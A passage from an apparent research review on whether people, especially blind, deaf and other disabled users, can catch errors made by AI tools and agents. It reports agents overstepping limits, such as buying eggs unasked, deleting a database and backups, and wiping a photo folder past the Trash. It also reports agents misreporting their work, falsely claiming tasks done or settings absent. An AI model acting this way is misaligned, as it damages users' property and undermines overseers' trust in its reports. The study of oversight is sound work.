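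A learning-support leader consulted for the same paper wanted people to be able to review AI-made adaptations, because a small change of wording can alter an exam question. The student who needs the simplified version would struggle to do this because it requires reading the original. An adult with an intellectual disability who uses AI to simplify an official letter would face the same difficulty. Like the blind person with the photographed letter, they would depend on the tool for the information needed to check it.

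People can also judge AI suggestions well in tasks they find hard. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025) tested writing aids with people who have aphasia, a loss of language ability that often follows a stroke. One participant typed "I fel hapy for baseball", and the software offered "feel" or "fall" to replace "fel". She rejected "fall" at once and joked that people would send an ambulance. She could recognise the right word even though she had trouble producing it, and she knew better than any outside checker what she had meant. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, and it might not happen with a long rewritten paragraph.

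Large surveys don't fill the gap. Of the 1,735 people who answered Silverman and colleagues' survey, 58 had a learning disability and nine had an intellectual disability. About 72% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, even though the survey was available in plain language. The survey didn't test how often people notice errors, and nine respondents would be far too few to estimate this for people with intellectual disabilities.

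### The misfitting view

The disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson uses the word "misfitting" for when a body and its surroundings don't match. A wheelchair user fits in a building with lifts and misfits in one with only stairs, though the person is the same in both. Alharbi and colleagues apply this idea to AI, so that the fault lies in the match between tool and person, not in the person. On their account, companies built image recognition mostly from sighted people's photographs, so it fits sighted users but not blind ones.

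AI tools fit some blind users poorly in more than one way. One participant owned a shirt with a picture of an Apsara, a dancer from Cambodian tradition, and Seeing AI described the dancer as an animal. The owner noticed the mistake because none of their shirts had an animal on it. Another participant tried to read a Quran with Arabic and English side by side, and the app failed on the English as well as the Arabic.

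If people miss errors because the tool or task is a poor match for their abilities, then changing either one should change how many errors they catch. Sighted people should also do badly when they check under the same conditions as blind people. *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* offers some support for the second prediction. When everyone had to find dictation errors by ear, blind and sighted people caught similar shares of them. Sighted people's usual advantage in this task probably comes from reading the text on the screen.

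Evidence for the first prediction is less direct. In *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), people with low vision tried an app that highlights things such as pavements on the phone's camera view. All of them noticed recognition errors by comparing the highlights with what they could see. One distrusted scattered patches of highlighting because they knew a pavement should be a continuous line. The app adds to the user's own view rather than replacing it, so users still have evidence to check it against. But nobody counted the errors that participants missed, and people with more sight would probably notice more errors with any app.

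The photographs in Garg and colleagues' study also support part of the view. Blind people took both the clear and the flawed pictures, and the models' accuracy depended heavily on picture quality. However, that result concerns how often the AI is wrong. Even if a model handled blurred pictures perfectly, its users would still be unable to check the few errors that remained.

The 3D-modelling study is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the view, in which better descriptions would solve the problem. Kim and colleagues designed their descriptions around a blind person's way of working and removed all errors, but participants still didn't know what they were missing. They conclude that words alone are unlikely to be enough for this kind of work. A defender of the misfitting view could reply that spoken language is a poor fit for a complicated shape, and that a printed model people can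 touch would fit better.

That reply is reasonable, but if every failure counts as a misfit of some kind, no result could ever contradict the view. The view is testable only when somebody names a particular change and predicts that it will help people catch more errors.

Alharbi and colleagues also argue that living with misfits gives disabled people expertise that sighted designers lack. The interviews support this for methods, since few sighted people would think of identifying vegetables by sound. It is less clear whether the expertise leads to a high detection rate. The blind participants in the dictation experiment had long experience of synthetic speech but did no better than sighted ones, and those in Hong and Kacorri's experiment missed half of the errors.

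Alharbi and colleagues question whether blind people should have to do the work of catching AI errors, even if they could catch every one with enough effort. Experiments can't settle that moral question. One alternative is to provide evidence that doesn't come through the AI. Some of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed had become wary of using AI to identify medicines and instead used ScripTalk, which identifies a medicine by a radio tag, so the result doesn't depend on the quality of a photo.

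## Supervising agents that act for the user

An agent changes things as it works, unlike the medicine labels, translations and X-rays in the earlier examples, which stayed the same while somebody checked them. By the time the user looks, the agent may have taken dozens of steps, and a mistake in one of them may already have cost money or destroyed a file.

### What changes when an AI acts

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, found that each request between October 2025 and April 2026 set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Longer chains give more chances for a mistake. If each action had a 1% chance of going wrong and the agent never caught its own errors, a chain of ten would contain at least one mistake about 10% of the time, and a chain of 100 about 63%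 of the time. Real agents do correct some of their mistakes, but the user has a lot to read to find the rest, since Claude Code wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn.

An agent also makes choices without asking. In the same sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, as judged by an AI model that read the transcripts. Most of these choices make no difference to the user, but some do. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and the agent bought a dozen for about $31 instead of only listing options, as an AI without the ability to buy them would have done.

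The results may also be spread over several programs. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents that were supposed to copy a chart from Excel into Word. Some copied the chart but never switched to Word, and others pasted it in the wrong place. The user has to look in both programs to check such a task, because the agent's account may be wrong. One participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* read in a log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, and believed it, although the cart held only two.

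Finally, some actions can't be undone. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a gym's booking system. When its user asked it to reverse this, it could not restore the member's place. In another case, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and the backups in about nine seconds. Of the 60 publicised incidents in which people could see a failure but had no time to step in, 54 involved agents working with high autonomy.

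If an agent's action can't be undone, even a user who is good at spotting mistakes has to catch the mistake before the agent acts, for example when it asks for approval.

Whether an action can be undone may depend on someone outside the conversation. When the company mentioned above lost its database, its cloud provider at first said the data could not be recovered. The provider later restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

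### The deleted family photographs

Wang and colleagues take their case of the deleted family photographs from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, which dates it to 7 February 2026. The entry's only source is an NDTV news report, *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, which retells posts on X by the user, a venture capitalist. The story is therefore one person's account, supported by a screenshot of the agent's explanation.

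The man had asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a computer's files, to organise his wife's desktop. Claude asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site, the agent then accidentally deleted a folder of more than 15,000 photographs while trying to rename it. The command it used bypassed the computer's Trash.

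The approval request concerned different files, so reading it more carefully would not have saved the photographs. The agent told the user about the loss. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes the screenshot, in which the agent admitted that its script had removed what it took to be a separate, empty folder.

Elsewhere in their paper, Wang and colleagues cite this case as an example of an agent misreading an ordinary request, an error the user could have caught if given the chance. The agent's own explanation implies that it understood the request but was wrong about the folder. That explanation may itself be wrong, so the cause remains uncertain. To stop the agent, the user would have had to see the command, understand it and know that the folder was full.

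The family got the photographs back after Apple's support staff pointed the man to a recovery feature in iCloud, the company's online storage service. Wang and colleagues don't mention this. The case is a good example of an action the user couldn't see, but the loss wasn't permanent. It could easily have been, because users have 30 days to recover deleted files, according to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*, and a folder of old photographs can go unopened for much longer. The agent's prompt admission may have mattered as much as the recovery feature.

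### Programmers who checked and still missed the error

To measure how often users catch an agent's mistakes, Dissanayake and colleagues planted errors in its work.

They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some described staying busy without evaluating anything, for instance by answering "yes" or telling the agent to fix whatever hadn't worked. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent ran. Another said finding an invented citation "snapped me out of it".

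In the experiment that followed, 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. In the last two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

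They easily found the visible failures, as expected, since they could not hand in a task until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The table shows the main way people found these defects.

| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required test | 65 |
| Tested something specific to the task | 40 |
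| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, so the detection rate was between 42% and 45%, depending on whether those two count as noticed. People who recognised a defect fixed it nearly nine times in ten, so most failures were failures to recognise the defect.

Most participants did some checking, but many of their checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. In 23 tasks, participants ran only generic checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not understand what it meant.

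Participants were usually confident in the code even when they left a silent defect in place. In 34 of those 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. They probably spent some of the extra time making the repair, so the difference doesn't show that spending longer would have revealed the other defects.

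After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had really worked. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but recognised far more of the defects. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and real users seldom get such prompt and reliable feedback.

The effect of seeing a failure may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so this is only weak evidence, though it fits what users said about relaxing after an agent does well.

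The overall rate of 39% depends on the defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the defects in another task. The published analysis also doesn't include a rate of false alarms on correct code, so it doesn't show how well people could tell good code from bad.

### A faster interface that raised false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of people checking everyday web tasks, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and logs its steps with screenshots.

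In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the children's price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Two participants realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

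Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three ways of summarising it. People did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, catching 39% of wrong answers. They often accepted an answer because the process looked reasonable, although a sensible plan can still contain a badly executed step. They did best with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, catching 65%. Each design was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

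The third study built this list into a new interface, which marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted and linked it to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants used both the original and the new interface to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong. The counts in this table were calculated from the paper's percentages and average ratings. Confidence ratings ran from 1 to 7.

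| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The detection rate was 54% with both the old and new interfaces, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface.

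The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original interface, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful sign of error. With the new one, that difference disappeared. The tick marks may have contributed. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed it as met. Participants also tended to check parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

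All these differences are uncertain because the study had 12 people. Participants missed nearly half of the wrong answers, even though the conditions were in some ways easier than everyday use. Everyone worked in technology and had used agents before, and their only job was to decide whether an answer was right. They could also search the web, and many did the task themselves.

### Approving and interrupting

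Approval requests are supposed to let people catch a mistake before it happens. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that doesn't by itself prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one command in 100 were dangerous.

To find out whether people were reading permission prompts, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. During each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

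The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than someone with 15 years of photographs on their computer. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most of these prompts. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that frequent requests are a poor way to get people's attention.

People object much more often to an agent's plans than to its commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas judging a command takes technical knowledge. Plans also appear less often. However, people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the 39% is not the rate at which they catch errors.

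Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study covered by The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. According to Anthropic, this is because new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

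This may be a sensible way to divide attention, but it works only for mistakes the user can see in time. The study counted interruptions, not errors, so it can't show which group catches more errors. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have been better at directing it from the start, or had tasks that suited it.

### What expertise adds

The coding experiment suggests that knowing the subject helps more than experience with agents. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the increase with skill is consistent with the idea that finding a defect depends on knowing what to test.

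Beginners were not correspondingly less confident. One participant said they understood what the code should produce but not everything about how it worked, and that they accepted it once the tests passed. Agents can put more people in this position, such as the marketing professionals who reviewed data analyses they could not have written.

Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions points the same way. An AI model rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, and another measure counted a session as a verified success if there was firm evidence that it had achieved its goal, such as passing tests. The company compared sessions with similar kinds and values of work:

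| | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

The important difference was between novices and everyone else, while profession mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. An accountant who knows exactly what a reconciliation script has to do may direct an agent well without being able to program.

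These figures are weaker evidence about detection than they seem. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Someone who caught mistakes was more likely to receive a high rating, so part of the link between expertise and success comes from how expertise was measured. The analysis also doesn't detect silent errors. A session with passing tests counts as a success even if the code contains the kind of defect that participants in the coding experiment missed.

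The same skills may not help a person follow what an agent is doing. People reading in a second language and people with dyslexia take longer to read thousands of words of log, and an approval request stops the agent's work until they have read it. Researchers do not seem to have measured how either group supervises agents.

### Blind users and partly completed tasks

An agent could save blind people a lot of effort, because most programs arrange their controls for sighted users. Kodandaram and colleagues gave eight blind people an agent to use on their own Windows computers for three weeks. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and the researchers built an interface that let participants give commands and review the agent's actions with a screen reader. The participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 programs.

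GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands, partly completed 34.3%, and failed at the remaining 13.2%. On the commands it partly completed, it got through an average of 68% of the necessary steps. Four other models later tested on the same commands each completed between 38% and 49% of them and partly completed about a third.

Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures don't show how often today's agents succeed. They also cover only the tasks participants chose to delegate. Some avoided tasks involving banking, passwords or personal documents, and some stopped trying certain kinds of task after repeated failures.

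Several of the partly completed or faulty results would be hard to notice without sight. The first two columns of this table come from the study, and the last is an inference from how screen readers work.

| Request | What the agent did | How a blind user could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Change the font to Arial and the size to 14 | Changed the font but not the size | Ask the screen reader for the text's formatting |
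| Insert a footer with the page number centred | Inserted the number but did not centre it | Go to the footer and check its alignment |
| Save a file as a PDF | Selected PDF but never pressed "Save" | Notice that the window is still open, or look for the new file |
| Create a new sheet in Excel | Created several | Move through the sheets one by one |

A screen reader speaks the words on a page, but it usually reports details such as font size and alignment only if the user asks or has changed the settings. A sighted person might see that the text is too small without looking for a mistake, but a blind person normally has to suspect that particular mistake and check for it. Users are less likely to do this when the agent has completed part of the task correctly, because someone who checks the font and hears "Arial" has good reason to think the agent carried out the whole request.

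The study is good evidence of how many of these errors blind users would have had to catch, but it did not measure how many they noticed. Four annotators judged the results from recordings, and there was no sighted group for comparison. Sighted people can also overlook a missing last step, and blind users might notice an unfinished export because they habitually listen for a spoken "Saved".

Sometimes the agent wrongly reported that something couldn't be done. One participant wanted custom margins in a Word document, but the agent failed to find the setting and reported that it didn't exist. This kind of mistake is easy to believe because it sounds like an honest admission. To disprove it, the user has to search the menus, which is slow with a screen reader and is the work they had hoped to avoid. A user who believes the report may also stop asking for that kind of help.

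In interviews, participants said they wanted to stay involved when an action was important or hard to verify. One wanted the agent to ask "before clicking something important". Participants also wanted the agent to explain what had changed and which options were available, so that they could take over. In the margins example, this explanation would have helped only if the agent had found the option, because otherwise the user would have heard about the wrong menu.

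## Tools and help for finding errors

A tool can raise everyone's detection rate and still widen the gap between users. Suppose two groups each meet 10 errors per 100 tasks and fix every error they notice. One tool adds links to long sources in English, which group A reads easily and group B reads with difficulty. Another shows the relevant passage in the user's own language. The figures are invented:

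| | Errors noticed, A and B | Errors left per 100 tasks, A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60% and 30% | 4 and 7 | 3 |
| Links to sources | 85% and 40% | 1.5 and 6 | 4.5 |
| Passage in the user's language | 65% and 55% | 3.5 and 4.5 | 1 |

Both tools help both groups. The links leave the fewest uncorrected errors in total, so a company that looked only at the average would choose them, but group B would then have four times as many as group A.

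Researchers have to test a tool on both the people who notice the fewest errors and a comparison group to learn whether it narrows the gap between them. The main experiments on such tools have tested only one group, so they can show whether a tool helps that group but not whether it narrows the gap.

### Evidence the user can judge

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested four kinds of help on people who could not read the output. Their 72 participants spoke English and knew little or no Spanish. Each saw 20 English sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations, half of which were good enough to share. Participants decided whether each translation was safe to send to a Spanish-speaking neighbour, then decided again with one of these aids:

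- Error highlights coloured the Spanish words that a checking model considered wrong.
- An explanation gave a language model's assessment of the translation in a few English sentences.
- A back-translation showed what Google Translate produced when it turned the Spanish back into English.
- A question-and-answer table listed questions about the English original, each answered once from the original and once from the back-translation. Colours showed whether the two answers matched.

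| Aid | Right decisions, before and after | Right decisions changed to wrong ones | Bad translations caught | Good translations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59% → 65% | 10.0% | 55% | 25% |
| Explanation | 63% → 69% | 13.3% | 68% | 29% |
| Back-translation | 60% → 72% | 7.2% | 62% | 20% |
| Question-and-answer table | 66% → 77% | 7.8% | 69% | 15% |

The third column shows what Ki and colleagues call over-reliance, as a share of all decisions. If over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, the relevant figure is the share of bad translations that people approved, which was 45% with highlights, 38% with back-translation, 32% with the explanation and 31% with the table.

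People caught about as many bad translations with the explanation as with the table, but with the explanation they rejected nearly twice as many good ones. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the group averages, was 0.6 without help, 0.8 with highlights, 1.0 with the explanation, 1.2 with back-translation and 1.5 with the table. The table's lead over back-translation is uncertain because people who got the table had started out more accurate, there were only 18 people per aid, and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

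Participants rated the explanation and the table equally helpful, so asking users which aid they like would not have revealed the difference. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar mismatch, in which explanations raised people's confidence without making them more accurate than the AI's answer alone had.

Error highlights are a tool that could widen the gap between users who know a language and users who don't. In the experiment, they marked words that users couldn't read, and one participant didn't see how they would help anyone who didn't already know Spanish. A bilingual person might find them very useful, but this is a guess because the experiment had no bilingual group.

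Back-translation can hide errors from its users. According to *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking multilingual machinery manuals, a bad translation of an idiom such as "tit for tat" can come back as perfect English because the system translating it back may restore the meaning the first system lost. The question-and-answer table also uses back-translation, so it can miss the same errors. *INVAR-Agri* cites an experiment in which back-translation made 52 users more confident but did not improve their translations. It also cites a study of physicians in which back-translation exposed a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did.

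The neighbour who receives the Spanish text needs different help, because someone who reads only Spanish can't use a back-translation into English. Ki and colleagues leave that case to future research.

The evidence an AI tool provides may be impractical for blind readers to use. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about scientific documents and links each answer to the records behind it. The paper acknowledges that these links don't show that an answer is correct or that a blind reader can practically check it by opening a data file. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced an AI's answer, are even less useful to blind readers because the explanation is itself an image. *Beyond Being Accurate*, the paper on 3D models, mentions an alternative called ImageExplorer, which let blind people explore an image by touch in layers and made them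 more sceptical of AI errors.

### Showing where descriptions disagree

Some blind people already compare the answers of several apps. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* tested software that does this for them. The software had each of three AI models describe an image three times, then either listed the nine descriptions or merged them into one text. The merged version showed alternatives side by side, such as a table top of "marble or glass or wood", and added a summary of agreements, disagreements and details that only one model mentioned.

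Fifteen blind people, six of whom had some light perception, looked for unreliable claims in descriptions of nine images. They had up to four minutes per image.

| | One description | List of nine | Combined form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Incorrect or speculative claims rightly flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

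People flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined form as with a single description. This does not mean the detection rate rose 4.9-fold, because nine descriptions contain many more claims than one, and therefore more errors to find. The more persuasive result is that the share of flags on factual claims that were wrong fell from about one in five with a single description to one in eight with the combined form.

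Reading nine descriptions with a screen reader is hard work. Thirteen participants said the list contained too much to process, and several struggled to remember earlier descriptions. Eleven liked the summary best. The researchers chose images that were likely to produce conflicting descriptions from the models, such as blurred photographs and complicated charts, so an ordinary picture would probably produce fewer useful differences.

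Participants relied almost entirely on inconsistency, which was the reason for 112 of the 118 flags with the combined form. This led to some false alarms. One participant doubted a correct reference to Romania on a map because only some of the models mentioned it. Relying on inconsistency also leaves people exposed when every model makes the same mistake. Another participant felt "pretty secure" about points all the models agreed on.

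### Why agreement is weak evidence

If three apps each misread 10% of labels and their mistakes were independent, all three would misread about one label in 1,000. But if glare in the photographs caused all the mistakes, the apps could all fail on the same 10%. Models can also share a mistake because they were trained on similar text or assign a high probability to the same wrong answer.

Tests show that language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but a user would have had no way to tell which one.

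Repeated answers from a model can also mislead users. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered each difficult science question 50 times. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in about three-quarters of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so consistency was a very weak sign that an answer was right. Consistency was more informative for a smaller model that wrote out its reasoning, whose consistent answers were wrong 28% of the time. A current model would get far more of these questions right.

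Comparing answers from different companies' apps may not help users much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to share errors if they came from the same developer, but also if they were more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers, and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Disagreement between apps is still a good reason to check an answer, but apps may agree because they share an error, so agreement is a poor reason to stop checking.

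Checking an AI's answer against a different kind of source is more reliable than asking a similar model. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) scans a tin's barcode and then checks whether the AI also describes the tin as beans. A blurred label may lead two image models to make the same mistake, but it doesn't change the barcode.

### Pausing an agent at a choice

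Users of an agent may not know that there was anything to decide. For *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) first had four blind or low-vision people use a web agent for a week. The agent reported 484 tasks as complete, but only 189 were. It had failed in 113. In the other 182, the request had left something open, such as the travel dates or which of several equally cheap drinks to buy, and the agent had carried on without asking. When the researchers reviewed some of these cases with the participants, the participants had been unaware of the other options 95% of the time.

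Morae is an agent designed to pause when the user has a real choice to make. At each step, its language model generates questions about whether several options fit the request or a detail is missing, then answers them from the page and the task history. If it finds a real choice, Morae collects the information the user needs, such as flavours and ratings, before pausing to present the options in a form that works with a screen reader.

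The researchers compared it with OpenAI's Operator on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause:

| | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary pauses made at the right step | 69.8% | 59.1% |
| Pauses that were necessary and well timed | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Success on tasks that required a pause | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success on tasks that required none | 44.8% | 55.5% |

Morae did better when there was a choice to make and worse when there wasn't. About four in ten of its pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong step, and it still missed three in ten of the choices it should have offered. These agents date from 2025, and newer ones may time their pauses better.

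Ten blind or low-vision people then tried nine tasks with each agent. They completed an average of 5.5 with Morae and 3.9 with Operator. They also made more choices that matched their preferences with Morae (4.0 compared with 3.0), but tasks took longer, averaging 129 seconds compared with 87. Some of Morae's advantage may come from its interface, because Operator streamed pictures of a remote browser, which participants' screen readers couldn't read.

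All ten participants preferred Morae, so the extra time seemed worthwhile to them in a two-hour session, but it might not over months of daily use. Programmers testing Claude Code refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing dozens of prompts, and people could similarly start to click through Morae's questions. One participant was happy to let the agent proceed alone but thought other blind users might want more frequent pauses, and suggested letting people set the level themselves.

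Pauses probably help blind users more than sighted users, who might see the other flavours on the page while the agent shops, but the experiment had no sighted group to confirm this. Pauses also deal only with choices the agent detects. If it misreads a price or wrongly registers a file as saved, nothing prompts it to pause. For these errors, Morae has a separate check in which a second AI model inspects the screen after the task. Participants said they were more aware of results with Morae than with Operator, but the experiment did not measure how many false reports of success they caught.

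### Help from other people

Another person can supply the evidence a user lacks. For example, a hearing person can compare captions with the speech and correct them for a deaf viewer. This reduces the number of errors that reach the viewer, but doesn't raise the viewer's own detection rate.

In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025), 60 hearing people corrected the captions of a ten-minute German video as it played. Working in groups of three, they reduced the word error rate from 9.3% to 6.2% on average. That is about 43 fewer errors in the video's 1,381 words, for half an hour of combined work per group.

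The correctors missed much of the video's content while correcting captions. In a quiz afterwards, they answered an average of 4 questions correctly, compared with 5.5 for 15 people who had only watched the video. They rated their workload at an average of 44 out of 100, compared with 13 for the viewers. A colleague who corrects captions during a meeting may therefore be unable to take part in it, and Kuhn and colleagues recommend giving the job to someone outside the audience.

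They also showed 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people parts of the same video with different numbers of caption errors. Participants found captions with error rates of about 2% or 5% easier to understand than those with about 10%. The participants didn't see the corrected captions, so the experiment supports the idea that fewer errors help but doesn't test the whole process. In discussions, participants valued human effort and found human captioners' mistakes more forgivable than the software's.

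Most corrections help only once, but *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2026) used them to retrain a speech recogniser. Twelve deaf or hard-of-hearing people read scripts aloud while a hearing partner corrected the captions of their speech. The software put the misheard words into new sentences, the speakers recorded these, and the recogniser learned from the recordings. After four rounds, the median word error rate had fallen from 49.5% to 34.5%.

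The error rate fell substantially, but about a third of the words were still wrong. The method required a median of four and a half minutes of recorded speech, not counting time spent reviewing and repeating recordings, and hearing partners made about 72 edits or marks per session. Some speakers found recording tiring, and participants were more willing to do it for work meetings than for casual conversation. Because the method reduces errors rather than only helping people spot them, the benefit can last after the helper has left. The speakers also made the final decision on each correction, which makes sense because they knew what they had meant.

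For blind people, a sighted helper is often the last resort. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* calls a human volunteer when the AI behaves oddly with money or a document. This works only if the person already suspects a problem, and it can reduce their privacy. Someone who uses an app to avoid asking for help also loses that independence whenever they need a person to check it.

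### Confidence scores

A confidence score is much cheaper than a human helper. It could help users decide where to focus their effort, if it is accurate and they understand it. *When Should I Trust This?* tested whether such indicators change what people believe. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw one chatbot answer about a physics problem, house plant care or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong; for example, the wrong starting dose was five times the correct one.

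People rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 on average on a five-point scale and wrong answers 3.63, so they could hardly tell them apart. Among those who saw some sign of the AI's confidence, high confidence raised the rating from 3.62 to 3.77. This increase was about as large as the difference between ratings of correct and wrong answers, and it did not differ significantly between the two kinds of answer.

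The researchers attached both high and low confidence scores to right and wrong answers. A score that matched the answer's accuracy would help people judge it, though apparently not by much. A misleading score also does some harm later, because people who had seen high confidence lost more trust when they learned that the answer was wrong.

Users also disagree about what confidence means. In interviews for the same study, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One person thought "very confident" meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that people attend to what a score means. Users in its experiment saw scores for the quality of an AI's explanation of an image, and relabelling the same scores as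 "AI confidence" made almost no difference to users' accuracy or overreliance.

Even an accurate low confidence score helps only people who have another way to find the right answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people sensibly accepted more high-confidence advice than low-confidence advice, but their decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. An accountant who sees "30% confident" beside a tax deduction can work out the right figure, while a newcomer may only become anxious. Confidence scores could therefore widen the gap between them. The paper also describes an experiment in which hedged wording led people to accept fewer answers but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

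### When one AI checks another

An automated checker looks for errors so that users don't have to. How much it narrows the gap between users depends on whether it repairs errors or only points them out. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors per 100 tasks. Without a checker, group A notices 60% of the errors and fixes 90% of those, while group B notices 30% and fixes 50% of those. A checker finds 7 of the 10 errors and never flags a correct output, and both groups come to rely on it completely.

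| | Errors left, group A | Errors left, group B |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| Checker warns, user repairs | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Checker repairs | 3 | 3 |

The warning helps both groups, but group B still can't fix half of the errors the checker finds. Automatic repair removes the gap because neither group's skill matters. Both groups then depend on the checker for the last three errors, and members of group A who would have caught some of them have stopped looking.

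Users who rely on a checker have to trust several things about it that they usually can't see. The checker needs to examine the real evidence, such as the file itself and not just the agent's account of it. The agent interface that raised people's false confidence based its tick marks on the agent's account. The checker also needs to make different mistakes from the AI it checks, and research on shared errors gives reason to doubt that it does.

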